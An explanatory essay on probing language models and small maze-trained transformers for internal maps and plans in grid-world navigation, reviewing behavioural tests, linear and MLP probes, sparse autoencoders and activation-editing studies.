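# Probing language models for maps and multi-step plans in grid-world navigation

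## Grid worlds, activations and probes

Grid-world navigation is a simple test of path-finding. An agent starts on a board of cells, some of them walls, and moves one cell at a time until it reaches a goal. Researchers can give the same test to a large language model, a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. They write the board out as characters, ask the model for a move, carry it out and present the new board. Researchers can tell from the scores how well the model navigates, but not whether anything inside it corresponds to a map of the board or a route worked out in advance, or whether it picks each move by some cruder rule.

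To probe a language model, researchers record the numbers it computes while it processes the board, then train a second, much smaller model to predict facts about the board from those numbers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI.

### The board and its best moves

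An *n* × *n* grid world has *n*² locations, each of which is a wall, an open cell or the goal. The agent has four actions: up, down, left and right. Moves are deterministic. The agent moves to the neighbouring cell in the chosen direction unless that cell is a wall, in which case it stays where it is. Arghal and colleagues treat this as a Markov decision process, the standard way to model a series of choices when the result of each action depends only on the current state and that action.

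Here is a 5×5 board, with the agent in red, the goal in green and the walls in black:

⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛
⬛🟥⬛🟩⬛
⬛⬜⬜⬜⬛
⬛⬜⬜⬜⬛
⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛

And here is the same board as text, in the symbols that Arghal and colleagues use (`#` for a wall, `_` for an open cell, `A` for the agent, `G` for the goal), with numbers for the rows and columns:

```
  0 1 2 3 4
0 # # # # #
1 # A # G #
2 # _ _ _ #
3 # _ _ _ #
4 # # # # #
```

In (row, column) coordinates, the agent is at (1,1) and the goal is at (1,3). A wall between them blocks the direct path, so the shortest route is down, right, right, up.

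An optimal policy lists, for every cell, the moves that lie on a shortest path to the goal. If *d*(*s*) is the smallest number of moves from cell *s* to the goal, a move is optimal at *s* when it takes the agent to a cell whose distance is *d*(*s*) − 1. The cells (1,1) and (3,1) are both four moves from the goal. Only down is optimal from (1,1), but up and right are both optimal from (3,1), so fair scoring has to count either move as correct there.

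### Why the moves are not enough

Suppose the model answers "right" at (1,1) and the agent bumps into the wall. Three different problems could produce this move. The model may be pursuing the goal but wrongly represent (1,2) as open, in which case right would be the best move available. It may have an accurate map but not be pursuing the goal. Or it may have an accurate map and be pursuing the goal, but fail to work out the detour. Arghal and colleagues' main reason for looking inside the model is that failure may reflect a lack of capability, and an action that is poor on the true board may be sensible on the board as the model represents it.

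Correct moves are no easier to interpret. Down is the only move at (1,1) that doesn't hit a wall, so a model with no information about the goal would always choose correctly there if it just avoided walls. More generally, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that two models can give identical outputs for identical inputs and still compute them in radically different ways.

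A tester can build boards on which the rules "head for the goal" and "avoid walls" lead to different moves, and so eliminate possible rules one at a time. But there are many possible rules, and the tester has to think of each one.

### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds something to the vector at each token. Barez and colleagues write the computation in layer ℓ as two additions (they leave out a rescaling step):

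h′<sub>ℓ</sub> = h<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + Attn<sub>ℓ</sub>(h<sub>ℓ−1</sub>)

h<sub>ℓ</sub> = h′<sub>ℓ</sub> + MLP<sub>ℓ</sub>(h′<sub>ℓ</sub>)

Attn stands for attention, the only step that moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, and uses them to form a weighted mixture of information from those tokens. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms the vector at each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's vector, so the vector after layer ℓ equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. The view of it as a shared channel that every layer takes its input from and adds its output to comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

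Here, an activation is the vector for one token at one layer, which has 2,880 entries in GPT-OSS-20B. The choice of token matters. If the token for cell (1,2) is a wall symbol, its activation is expected to encode "wall". At a token after the whole board, any information about (1,2) must have arrived through attention.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A reasoning model uses this loop to produce a chain of thought, which is written reasoning such as "the cell on the right is a wall, so go down", before it gives its answer. Two natural moments to take activations are just before the chain of thought starts, when the model has only the prompt as input, and just after it ends, when the input also includes the reasoning, which may already state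 a decision.

### Probes

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method. A model *f* processes an input *x*, and researchers record its activation at layer *l*, written *f<sub>l</sub>*(*x*). They pair each activation with the correct value of some property *z*, such as the content of cell (1,2), and train a classifier *g* to predict *z* from *f<sub>l</sub>*(*x*). Then they test *g* on examples that were not used to train it. The model *f* does not change during this process. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) fits such classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compares them to thermometers, because they take measurements in many places without changing what they measure.

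The simplest kind is the linear probe. For an activation *h* it computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

The matrix *W* has one row of weights for each possible answer. To score an answer, the probe multiplies each entry of the activation by the matching weight in that answer's row, adds up the results, and adds a constant from *b*. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to raise the probability of the correct labels. This optimisation problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

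An MLP probe puts at least one hidden layer in between. With a single hidden layer, and with the constants that Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, leave out for brevity, it is

p = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. (The name is the same as for the MLP inside a transformer layer because the kind of network is the same. The probe is a separate object, and the language model never receives its output.)

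The hidden layer lets an MLP probe decode some features that a linear probe can't. For example, suppose an activation has just two entries, h₁ and h₂. The first is +1 if the agent is in the top half of the board and −1 if it is in the bottom half, and the second gives the same information for the goal. A linear probe can't decode whether the agent and goal are in the same half. Its score would have to be positive for (1,1) and (−1,−1), and those two scores add up to 2*b*, where *b* is the probe's bias, so *b* would have to be positive. Its score would also have to be negative for (1,−1) and (−1,1), and those scores add up to 2*b* too, so *b* would have to be negative. An MLP probe needs only two hidden units, ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and ReLU(h₂ − h₁), whose sum is 0 when the halves match and 2 when they don't.

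MLP probes are more powerful than linear probes but have many more parameters. To classify one cell as wall, open, agent or goal from 2,880 numbers, a linear probe uses 11,524 parameters, while an MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units uses about 2.95 million.

Researchers decode a whole board either by training a separate probe for each cell or by training one probe that takes a cell's coordinates along with the activation. The predictions for all the cells together form the decoded map.

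### Scoring a decoded map

Say that a probe, given an activation from the example board, produces this:

```
  0 1 2 3 4
0 # # # # #
1 # A _ G #
2 # A _ G #
3 # _ _ G #
4 # # # # #
```

Accuracy is the share of cells with the right label. Four are wrong, so accuracy is 21 out of 25, or 84%. But 17 of the 25 cells are walls, so a probe that labeled every cell "wall" regardless of the activation would score 68% without locating the agent or the goal.

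Recall and precision are computed for one kind of cell at a time. For goal cells, for example, recall is the share of true goal cells that the probe labels as goal, and precision is the share of cells labelled as goal that are true goal cells.

| Cell type | True cells | Cells given this label | Correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 17 | 16 | 16 | 94% | 100% |
| Open | 6 | 4 | 3 | 50% | 75% |
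| Agent | 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Goal | 1 | 3 | 1 | 100% | 33% |

In the goal row, recall is perfect, but the map shows the goal in three places. High recall with low precision means that the probe finds the goal's neighbourhood but not its exact cell. Reporting only recall would make the map look much more accurate than it is.

The decoded map also lacks the wall at (1,2). Right is the optimal move on that map, so if the model had answered "right" on this board, there would be some evidence for the faulty-map explanation.

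### Maps and plans as claims about activations

"Cognitive map" is a term from psychology that Edward C. Tolman used in "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948), after years of experiments with rats in mazes. EBSCO's *Cognitive maps* defines it as an internal representation of spatial relationships that makes navigation possible, and traces it to Tolman's search for learning that does not immediately show in performance. Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) describes one of the best-known tests, in which rats learned a route to food, then found that route closed and other paths fanning out around it. If the rats had learned only which turns led to food, they should have taken a path close to the old one, but they chose a path that pointed towards the food.

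This elegant experiment counts against a pure habit of turning, but a sense of the food's direction could explain the result without a map of the maze. People also dispute what Tolman meant. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that readers distort Tolman's paper when they take it as an early theory of inner representations.

Arghal and colleagues use the term "cognitive map" more narrowly, for the grid that a probe decodes from a language model's activations. They also call the grid's content the model's "beliefs". Both terms are shorthand here. Saying that a model has a cognitive map of the board means that a probe can use the model's activations to recover roughly what is in each cell of a board the probe was not trained on.

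"World model" is a broader term. In this line of work, it usually means that the activations encode the state of the environment: the layout, the agent's position and the goal's position. Elsewhere in AI, it often also means a component that predicts what the environment will do next, and a decoded map is not evidence of such a component. A plan is a sequence of moves that the activations encode before the agent makes them. Decoding "down, right, right, up" from a single moment would be initial evidence of a plan, but decoding only "down" at (1,1) would not.

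### Decodable, in what form, and used?

Probing results tend to run together three questions that have separate answers.

The prompt describes the entire board, so no layer can add information about it. When a probe decodes a fact about the board, it shows that a particular activation has kept the information in a form that a small classifier can use. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, later layers can hold no more information about a picture than earlier ones, but Alain and Bengio found that the error of their linear probes fell from 94% after the first block of layers they measured to 31% after the last. A poor result is only weak evidence that the fact is absent, because the probe may be too simple to find it.

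If a linear probe succeeds, a weighted sum of the activation's entries is enough to recover the fact. If only an MLP probe succeeds, the activation may hold the fact in a more complex form, or the probe may be computing it from other information. The two-entry example shows why these are hard to tell apart. The activation there held the agent's half and the goal's half directly but had no separate entry for "same half"; the probe computed that. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activation has lost nothing of the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training examples can learn any task by itself. Belinkov reports that some researchers prefer linear probes for this reason, while others want the most powerful probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information is there. The two camps seem to be answering different questions. A strong probe is suitable for finding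 out whether the information is present, but a weak one is safer for judging whether the model has already computed the fact.

However accurate a probe is, it cannot show on its own that the model uses the fact it decodes. An activation may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, as Barez and colleagues note, and a probe would still find it. Belinkov reviews experiments on language that had mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's activations, which made the model better at matching verbs to their subjects. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties that their probes could decode very well, but this did not necessarily make the model's predictions much worse. Finding out whether the model uses a fact therefore requires intervening on the model. In a grid world, that means changing the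 part of the activation that seems to encode the goal's position and checking whether the next move changes.

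## Setting up the navigation task and measuring behaviour

A probing study begins by testing the model's behaviour on the task. The boards have to be hard enough that the model needs a route but easy enough that it often finds one. The researchers also need to know how much they can learn from the model's moves alone, without probing.

### The GPT-OSS-20B task

Arghal and colleagues build their boards in MiniGrid, a software package for grid-world experiments, and write them out so that each cell is one token. Language models tend to make mistakes about single characters when one token covers several of them. Using one token per cell makes these mistakes less likely and gives every cell its own activation. But the format is artificial, since in practice a layout is more likely to be given as a description, an image or a list of connections.

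The model sees the whole board before every move. Unlike in most real navigation, it never has to remember an earlier view, guess what hidden cells contain, or choose between exploring and heading for the goal, so none of these can explain a wrong move.

Full view also allows an exact answer key. Arghal and colleagues compute the optimal policy with A*, a search algorithm that always extends the path with the lowest value of

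f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here *g*(*s*) is the number of moves it took to reach cell *s*, and *h*(*s*) is the Manhattan distance from *s* to the goal, which is the number of rows between them plus the number of columns. From (1,1) on the example board, the Manhattan distance to the goal at (1,3) is 2, but the wall makes the true distance 4. Walls can only lengthen a route, so *h* never overestimates the true distance, which guarantees that A* finds a shortest path.

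The boards come in five sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities, from 0 (open) to 1 (a maze with only one route between any two cells). Varying size and density separately shows how much each contributes to the difficulty. Arghal and colleagues generate 10 random boards for each combination, so that scores don't depend on a single layout, and run the model 10 times on each board, for a total of 3,000 runs.

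The model's answers vary from run to run, so Arghal and colleagues estimate its uncertainty at a given cell from how often it chooses each move there across repeated runs. They can't use the probability the model assigns to its final answer, because this is close to 1 once the model has picked a move in its written reasoning. The estimates are rough for cells that only one or two runs visit.

Each run stops after 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route takes. On the example board, that would be six moves, enough for one step in the wrong direction and one step back. The limit filters out runs in which the model moves back and forth between the same cells, but a run that would have reached the goal more slowly also counts as a failure.

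Finally, Arghal and colleagues set the model's reasoning effort to "low" because GPT-OSS-20B did not finish reasoning on large or dense boards, even with 10,000 tokens. Using the same setting for every board keeps the results comparable, but they show how the model performs with brief reasoning rather than the best it could do.

### What the moves show

Accuracy here is the share of moves that are optimal. It falls as the boards get larger (averaged over densities):

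| Board size | 7×7 | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.3% | 95.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

It also falls as they fill with walls (averaged over sizes):

| Wall density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100.0% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |

Distance from the goal matters too, but once size and density are held fixed, it makes a clear difference only on the larger boards.

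The perfect score on open boards is weak evidence of a map. Without walls, every move that reduces the Manhattan distance is optimal, so the model only has to compare its own coordinates with the goal's. The mazes at density 1 are a better test, but an agent that avoided walls and otherwise guessed would still be right about half the time in a corridor. A corridor cell has two open neighbours, one of which leads to the goal, and the prompt template contains no record of earlier moves. The model's 66.6% is better than guessing, but not by enough to show that it usually works out the whole route. Arghal and colleagues compare the model with the optimal policy but not with simple rules such as avoiding walls and guessing, which would have been useful.

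Arghal and colleagues also altered the boards in four ways that leave the difficulty unchanged: reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, transposing them (exchanging rows and columns), and swapping the start with the goal. They compared scores across 300 pairs of boards and found no significant change in success rate or accuracy under any of the four (the smallest p-value was 0.179). They conclude that the model responds to the task and not to incidental features of a layout.

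I think of this as a partial check.

If the goals lie in all directions across the 300 boards, a habit of favouring "up" would raise the score on some rotated boards and lower it on others. The statistical test is designed to detect a shift in one direction, so it could miss these opposing changes. And a rule such as "get closer to the goal unless a wall is in the way" works equally well in every orientation.

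On boards where a locked door blocks the route, the model has to fetch a key first. It did so and reached the goal in all 100 runs. With the door removed, the key is useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only 2.8% of its moves on these boards were non-optimal, and 75% of those went towards the key, so the 75% figure is based on few moves. On boards with two equally short routes, one of them past a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs on these boards, compared with 75.5% on the same boards without the key.

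Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. A simpler explanation is that the model is following its prompt. In the single prompt they list for all the key boards, they tell the model that it must pick up the key before it can open the door. Either way, a detour towards a key does not mean that the model has lost track of the goal.

### Hidden boards and long sequences

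Arghal and colleagues had planned to repeat the experiments on boards partly covered by fog. The model could see up to three cells away from the agent unless a wall blocked the view, and cells stayed visible once seen. The prompt included the whole conversation and a record of past positions and moves. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, backtracked needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Neither high reasoning effort nor adding the model's earlier reasoning to the conversation helped.

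Arghal and colleagues then tried GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time. It made the same mistakes, except that it did not walk into walls. Its written reasoning focused on the current position and did not account for past moves. They give no success rates for this trial, so it is best read as a set of observations about models from late 2025.

Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) report better results on a similar task in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*. Their boards measure 19×21, and each move reveals the 5×5 area around the agent. The software adds this area to a map in the prompt, and the map shows the goal from the start. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, the larger version of GPT-OSS-20B, reached the goal in every run on all three layouts.

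But the models mostly took detours. On the medium layout, where the shortest route is 25 moves, GPT-5 averaged 48 moves and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 52 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Runs of that length would have failed under a limit of 1.5 times the shortest route. Some of the detour is unavoidable, since no agent can plan around walls it hasn't seen. It is unclear how much, because Sandfuchs and colleagues did not run a conventional algorithm that replans as the map fills in.

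The form of the memory may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Sandfuchs and colleagues showed the models only the current map and the one before it, because longer histories had led to confusion and loops. The agents in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) instead received a raw history of moves and observations, with no map. None of the four models tested beat a random walk on mazes of 5×4 or larger.

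Newer models have done far better at exploring unfamiliar environments. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

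OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same kinds of change. OpenAI is reporting on its own model, but ARC Prize's results for Astra also suggest that a model can score poorly because of what the harness discards.

Although ARC-AGI-3 is a different task from the fog trial, Astra's result makes it hard to treat the failures of 2025 as a limit on language models in general. The result is weaker evidence about internal maps, because at least part of Astra's map was in text. Under the standard harness, it wrote itself notes that recorded details such as the player's coordinates and the direction it was facing.

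In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict changes to a grid without exploring or navigating it. They gave six models a starting grid of about 250 cells in two, three or four dimensions, along with exact rules and a list of events, such as reflecting a region or sliding objects until they hit an obstacle. The models had to predict the entire final grid. GPT-5.6 Sol got every cell right in 95% of cases after one event, but in only 13% after 64.

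This apparent collapse could come from small errors that compound. If the model handled each event correctly 95% of the time, and errors were independent, it would get only about 4% of the 64-event cases entirely right. An all-or-nothing score also doesn't show how much of the board the model got right. After 64 events, its final grids still had 81.6% of their cells correct on average, compared with 51.0% for copying the starting grid. Xu and colleagues add that linking these outcomes to internal representations would require evidence about the computation in between.

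### Text format and the case against a spatial model

In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude from the models' behaviour that language models do not develop robust spatial world models. They tested four models on mazes from 5×5 to 9×9, with 50 mazes per size, and asked for the complete path as a series of coordinates.

Each maze came in two text formats. One was a grid of characters, much like the boards above. The other was an adjacency list, which names every pair of connected cells. For the example board, such a list would include `(1,1) <--> (2,1)` but no entry joining (1,1) to (1,2), because (1,2) is a wall. Li and colleagues also varied the prompt, and some versions told the model to think step by step before answering. These are the scores on 5×5 mazes:

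| Model | List, basic prompt | List, step by step | Grid, basic prompt | Grid, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8% | 86% | 34% | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 30% | 32% | 32% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0% | 78% | 0% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 74% | 16% | 30% |

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a genuine map of the maze should do about equally well in both formats. When told to think step by step, three of the four models did much better with the list than with the other format, so Li and colleagues infer that these models rely on format-specific methods.

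The scoring makes this inference less secure. The mazes contain loops and can have several valid routes, but an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the stored solution. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that this matters. Without worked examples, it never scored above 32% on 5×5 paths in list format. But when Li and colleagues asked which of two cells in a 5×5 maze was closer to a third cell, measured along the maze's paths, it answered every question correctly, which seems hard to do without being able to find short routes.

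The grid scores are also suspiciously similar. With step-by-step prompting, all four models scored between 26% and 34% on 5×5 grids and between 10% and 14% on 9×9 grids, although their list scores varied widely. The scoring or the conversion between formats may have capped the grid scores, or the grid format may be equally hard for all four models. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), a benchmark with four input formats, avoids the problem of multiple routes by using mazes in which only one path joins any two cells.

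Even if the gap between formats is real, it has more than one possible explanation. A model might fail to turn rows of characters into a map but navigate well once it has one. Or it might have no map and search through the list one connection at a time. People usually have the opposite format preference. Most could trace a small maze on paper but would struggle with the same maze written as forty pairs of coordinates, which wouldn't show that they lacked a sense of space. The format may change what a model's activations encode as well as its answers.

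Li and colleagues also argue that models do not build up knowledge of a maze. They asked four distance questions in a row, the last identical to the first, and Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini worked through the repeated question from scratch. But whether a model reuses an answer is weak evidence of whether it has a good map. These two models were also the most accurate on the small mazes. Claude-Haiku-4.5 did refer back to its earlier analysis, and it was equally accurate on the original and repeated questions at every maze size, but on 5×5 mazes it scored 50%, no better than guessing.

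The results support the narrower claim that these models could not reliably solve the same maze across formats and prompts, but they don't show why. Claude-Haiku-4.5 rose from 0% to 78% when the only change was an instruction to think first, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the ability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models may encode spatial structure internally without using it consistently, and they suggest using probing classifiers to check.

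## Small transformers trained on mazes and grid walks

Researchers can probe either a general-purpose model such as GPT-OSS-20B or a small transformer trained from scratch only on mazes or grid walks.

Researchers who train a small transformer choose its training data, so they can train two copies on different kinds of route and see which of them learns a map. Outsiders can neither choose nor inspect the training data of GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI has not published. Experiments on small models also take less compute. The maze transformers described below have between 1 million and 20 million parameters, at most about a thousandth as many as GPT-OSS-20B, so researchers can edit activations thousands of times and observe the effects. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026), a collection of small mazes for training transformers from random starting weights, also cites low cost and transparency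 as advantages. Its training and validation examples come from different mazes, so a model cannot do well on validation by memorising layouts.

We may learn little about general-purpose models from studying small transformers. A small transformer is trained on a single task, so if a map improves its predictions at all, no other subject needs the capacity that the map would use. GPT-OSS-20B learned from many kinds of text, and grids can only have been a small part of it. Finding a map in a maze transformer therefore shows that a transformer can form one, but not that a general-purpose model does.

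### A maze decoded from one token

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained transformers on texts with four parts: a list of the maze's open connections, the start cell, the target cell and the shortest path between them. Each cell has its own token. The connections come in random order, so cells that are close together in the maze can be far apart in the text. In a test, the model gets everything up to the token that marks the start of the path and has to write the path.

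The smaller of the two models studied closely, "hallway", has 6 layers and about 1.2 million parameters, and it learned only from mazes without forks. The larger one, "jirpy", has 12 layers and about 9.6 million parameters, and its training mazes had many forks. On new 6×6 mazes with forks, jirpy wrote exactly the shortest path 82.4% of the time and hallway only 24.2%. Hallway still ended at the target in 94.5% of these mazes, but mostly by going through walls, and only 37.5% of its paths were legal.

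Ivanitskiy and colleagues looked for a map in the activation at the token that opens the path, which is the last token of the prompt and so comes after the whole maze. They trained a separate linear probe for each combination of layer, cell and direction, with four directions per cell. A probe predicts a wall if its weighted sum is above 0.5. With 12 layers and a 6×6 maze, that would be 144 probes per layer, or 1,728 in total.

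Jirpy's probes worked best at layer 2, where their average accuracy was above 90%. But in a 6×6 maze, 24 of the 144 probes at a layer test for a wall at the outer boundary, where there always is one, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that such probes can score 100% without using the activation. If the maze has only one route between any two cells, the correct answer for 70 of the other 120 probes is "open". A rule that answered "wall" at the boundary and "open" everywhere else would score 65%, so the probes decoded a good deal of real information from the activations.

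The reconstructed mazes had both missing walls and extra walls. At 90% accuracy, about 14 of the 144 answers would be wrong, and in a maze with only one route between any two cells, a single extra wall cuts some cells off from the rest. The decoded map mostly matches the maze, but someone navigating by it would sometimes get stuck.

Hallway did not form a clear linear map, which makes sense given its training on mazes without forks. In such a maze, the model has to choose a direction only at the start and can then follow the corridor. The attention step in each layer has several heads, each with its own weights, and one head in hallway concentrated on cells one step away along an open connection. A model can follow a corridor this way without encoding the rest of the maze at a single token.

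Jirpy is also about eight times larger than the other model, which confounds the comparison between them. In a wider set of models, Ivanitskiy and colleagues could not decode a linear map from some that solved mazes well, although they could from the very best. During jirpy's training, the probes and its maze-solving improved most at the same times. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this suggestive but incomplete evidence that the map plays a causal role.

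### Adding and removing connections

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested whether the map plays a causal role by editing it and checking whether the path changed. Researchers had already done something similar with transformers trained on the board game Othello. Spies and colleagues used two new maze models, "Stan" and "Terry", with 6 layers and about 19 million parameters each. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. They differ mainly in how they encode a token's position in the text. Stan adds a learned vector for each position, while Terry rotates vectors inside the attention step by an angle that depends on the position.

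Each entry in the list of connections takes up four tokens: a cell, a connector, a second cell and a semicolon. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's copy information from the two cells to the semicolon. If the maze were coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's three copying heads would attend mainly to cells of one colour, and the other two mainly to cells of the other colour. Neighbouring cells always have different colours, so together the heads pick up both ends of a connection.

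This suggests that the semicolon's activation encodes the connection. To check, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations after the first layer. This network learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. A feature's weight is how active it is. The list had four times as many features as the activation had dimensions, and on average 21 features were active at once in Terry and 28 in Stan. When they replaced the original activations with the rebuilt ones, the models behaved as before, so the features had captured the information the models used.

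Unlike a probe, an autoencoder trains without labels, so its features are unlabeled. Spies and colleagues found the relevant ones with decision trees, classifiers that apply a series of yes-or-no tests to how active each feature is. For each possible connection, they trained a tree to predict from the features at the semicolon whether the maze contained it. In Terry, a single feature was enough for each connection. Stan used two, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections.

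The attention analysis and the autoencoder identified the same features. When Spies and colleagues replaced a head's output at a semicolon with its average over mazes that lacked a given connection, the features for that connection changed. In Stan, each head affected the features for connections in its own part of the board, as the attention weights had suggested.

Spies and colleagues then edited the features, using 200 examples for each connection. To add a connection, they set its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had seen in a small sample. To remove one, they set the feature to zero. An edit succeeded if the model then behaved as if it were in the altered maze. In one example, they switched on Terry's feature for a connection between (1,2) and (1,3) that the prompt did not list, and Terry changed its path to fit the altered maze.

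Adding connections worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. However, only the results from Terry support this asymmetry. Removal never worked in Stan, but that was because the test mazes needed an extra connection for the researchers to remove. This made the prompts longer than any Stan had trained on, and Stan failed on these mazes even before the edit. Adding a connection worked in 35% of cases in Stan, so the model could sometimes process an extra connection when it was added as a feature, even though it failed when the connection was in the prompt.

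The asymmetry in Terry could also arise because the prompt lists openings but never walls. No token in the prompt contradicts a feature that researchers switch on. But when they switch one off, the tokens for the two cells remain, and later layers may be able to recover the connection from them. Erasing the feature and the information at those two tokens together would help separate the explanations.

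Spies and colleagues report that earlier attempts to steer maze models along the directions found by linear probes had failed. They argue that in a model with a two-part code like Stan's, a probe's direction for one connection would mix in the shared feature. Editing along that direction would then disturb more than that connection, even if the direction decodes the connection well.

### Random walks against shortest paths

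In these mazes, the prompt lists every connection. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, gave their models only a walk. They trained GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, on open 4×4 grids whose cells have random two-letter names. A text looks like this:

`ab EAST cd SOUTH ef NORTH cd`

The names change with every grid, so the model cannot memorise where "cd" is and must infer each cell's position from the moves.

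They compared three models, each trained on a million grids:

| Model | Text it reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Random walk of 120 steps | The next step of the walk |
| SP-Hamiltonian | Walk that visits all 16 cells once | The shortest path between two cells |
| SP-Random Walk | Random walk of 10 to 50 steps | The shortest path between two cells |

The third model started as a copy of the second and then received further training.

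The foraging model generalised best. It predicted a valid next step 98.3% of the time on 5×5 grids, larger than any it had trained on. SP-Hamiltonian scored 100% on its own task, but only 3.6% on paths from one edge of a 5×5 grid to the opposite edge, and 0% when the input walk had a different length. SP-Random Walk was in between, with 42.2% on 5×5 grids.

Baumgartner and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict a cell's coordinates from the activation at its name. In the foraging model, *R*², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for, rose from 0.15 at layer 1 to about 0.93 at layer 8. The probe's directions for the two coordinates were almost perpendicular, so the activations encode them nearly independently.

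Baumgartner and colleagues also intervened on the model as it completed loops, such as north, west, south, east, where the right answer is the name of the starting cell. At the input to one layer, they erased the activations of all the direction words except the last. If the model has already used those words to update its position by that layer, erasing them should not reduce accuracy. For loops of 4 to 12 moves, accuracy was near zero when they erased the words in early layers, but it jumped to 100% from layer 8 onwards, and the probe also did best at layer 8. For two-move loops, accuracy was already 100% when they erased the words at layer 2, because heads in layer 1 look up the previous cell.

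The model also seems to use the map only when it has enough information. After two or three steps, its predicted moves were all valid, but it had a strong bias towards going back, which is always legal. Accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps, then rose above 96% beyond 30 steps, while the bias faded.

The shortest-path models had no such jump. Their accuracy recovered only gradually as the researchers erased direction words at later and later layers, so these models used the directions throughout. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the models track position by following the path, without building a map that can replace it. SP-Hamiltonian also had nearly identical activations for cells that mirror each other across the middle of the grid, apparently a shortcut that exploits the symmetry of its training walks.

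The evidence is less complete for the shortest-path models, because Baumgartner and colleagues report probe scores only for the foraging model. For the others they rely on principal component analysis, which plots the directions in which activations vary most and can miss a map encoded in directions with less variation. The erasure tests also used different tasks, with loops for the foraging model and shortest paths for the others. The models differed in their training targets as well as their inputs. The shortest-path models were trained to predict only the path, not the walk, which may be why SP-Random Walk still depended on directions even though its inputs included random walks.

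### The same contrast in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) report similar evidence from a much larger map in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each model reads the origin, the destination and the turns so far, and predicts the next turn. They trained some models on shortest paths, some on "noisy" shortest paths, computed after random changes to the street lengths, and some on random walks. When they reconstructed a street map from each model's routes, the map contained impossible streets, and they concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the real one.

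In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same models' activations. They averaged the activations recorded when the taxi was at each intersection, then inferred its location from a new activation by finding the most similar average. They also tried to "teleport" the taxi by subtracting one intersection's direction from the activation and adding another's, and checked whether the model then made the right move from there. The detour test comes from Vafa and colleagues, who forced the taxi off its preferred route three-quarters of the time.

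| Training routes | Intersections decoded | Intersections teleported to | Rides completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 0.0% |
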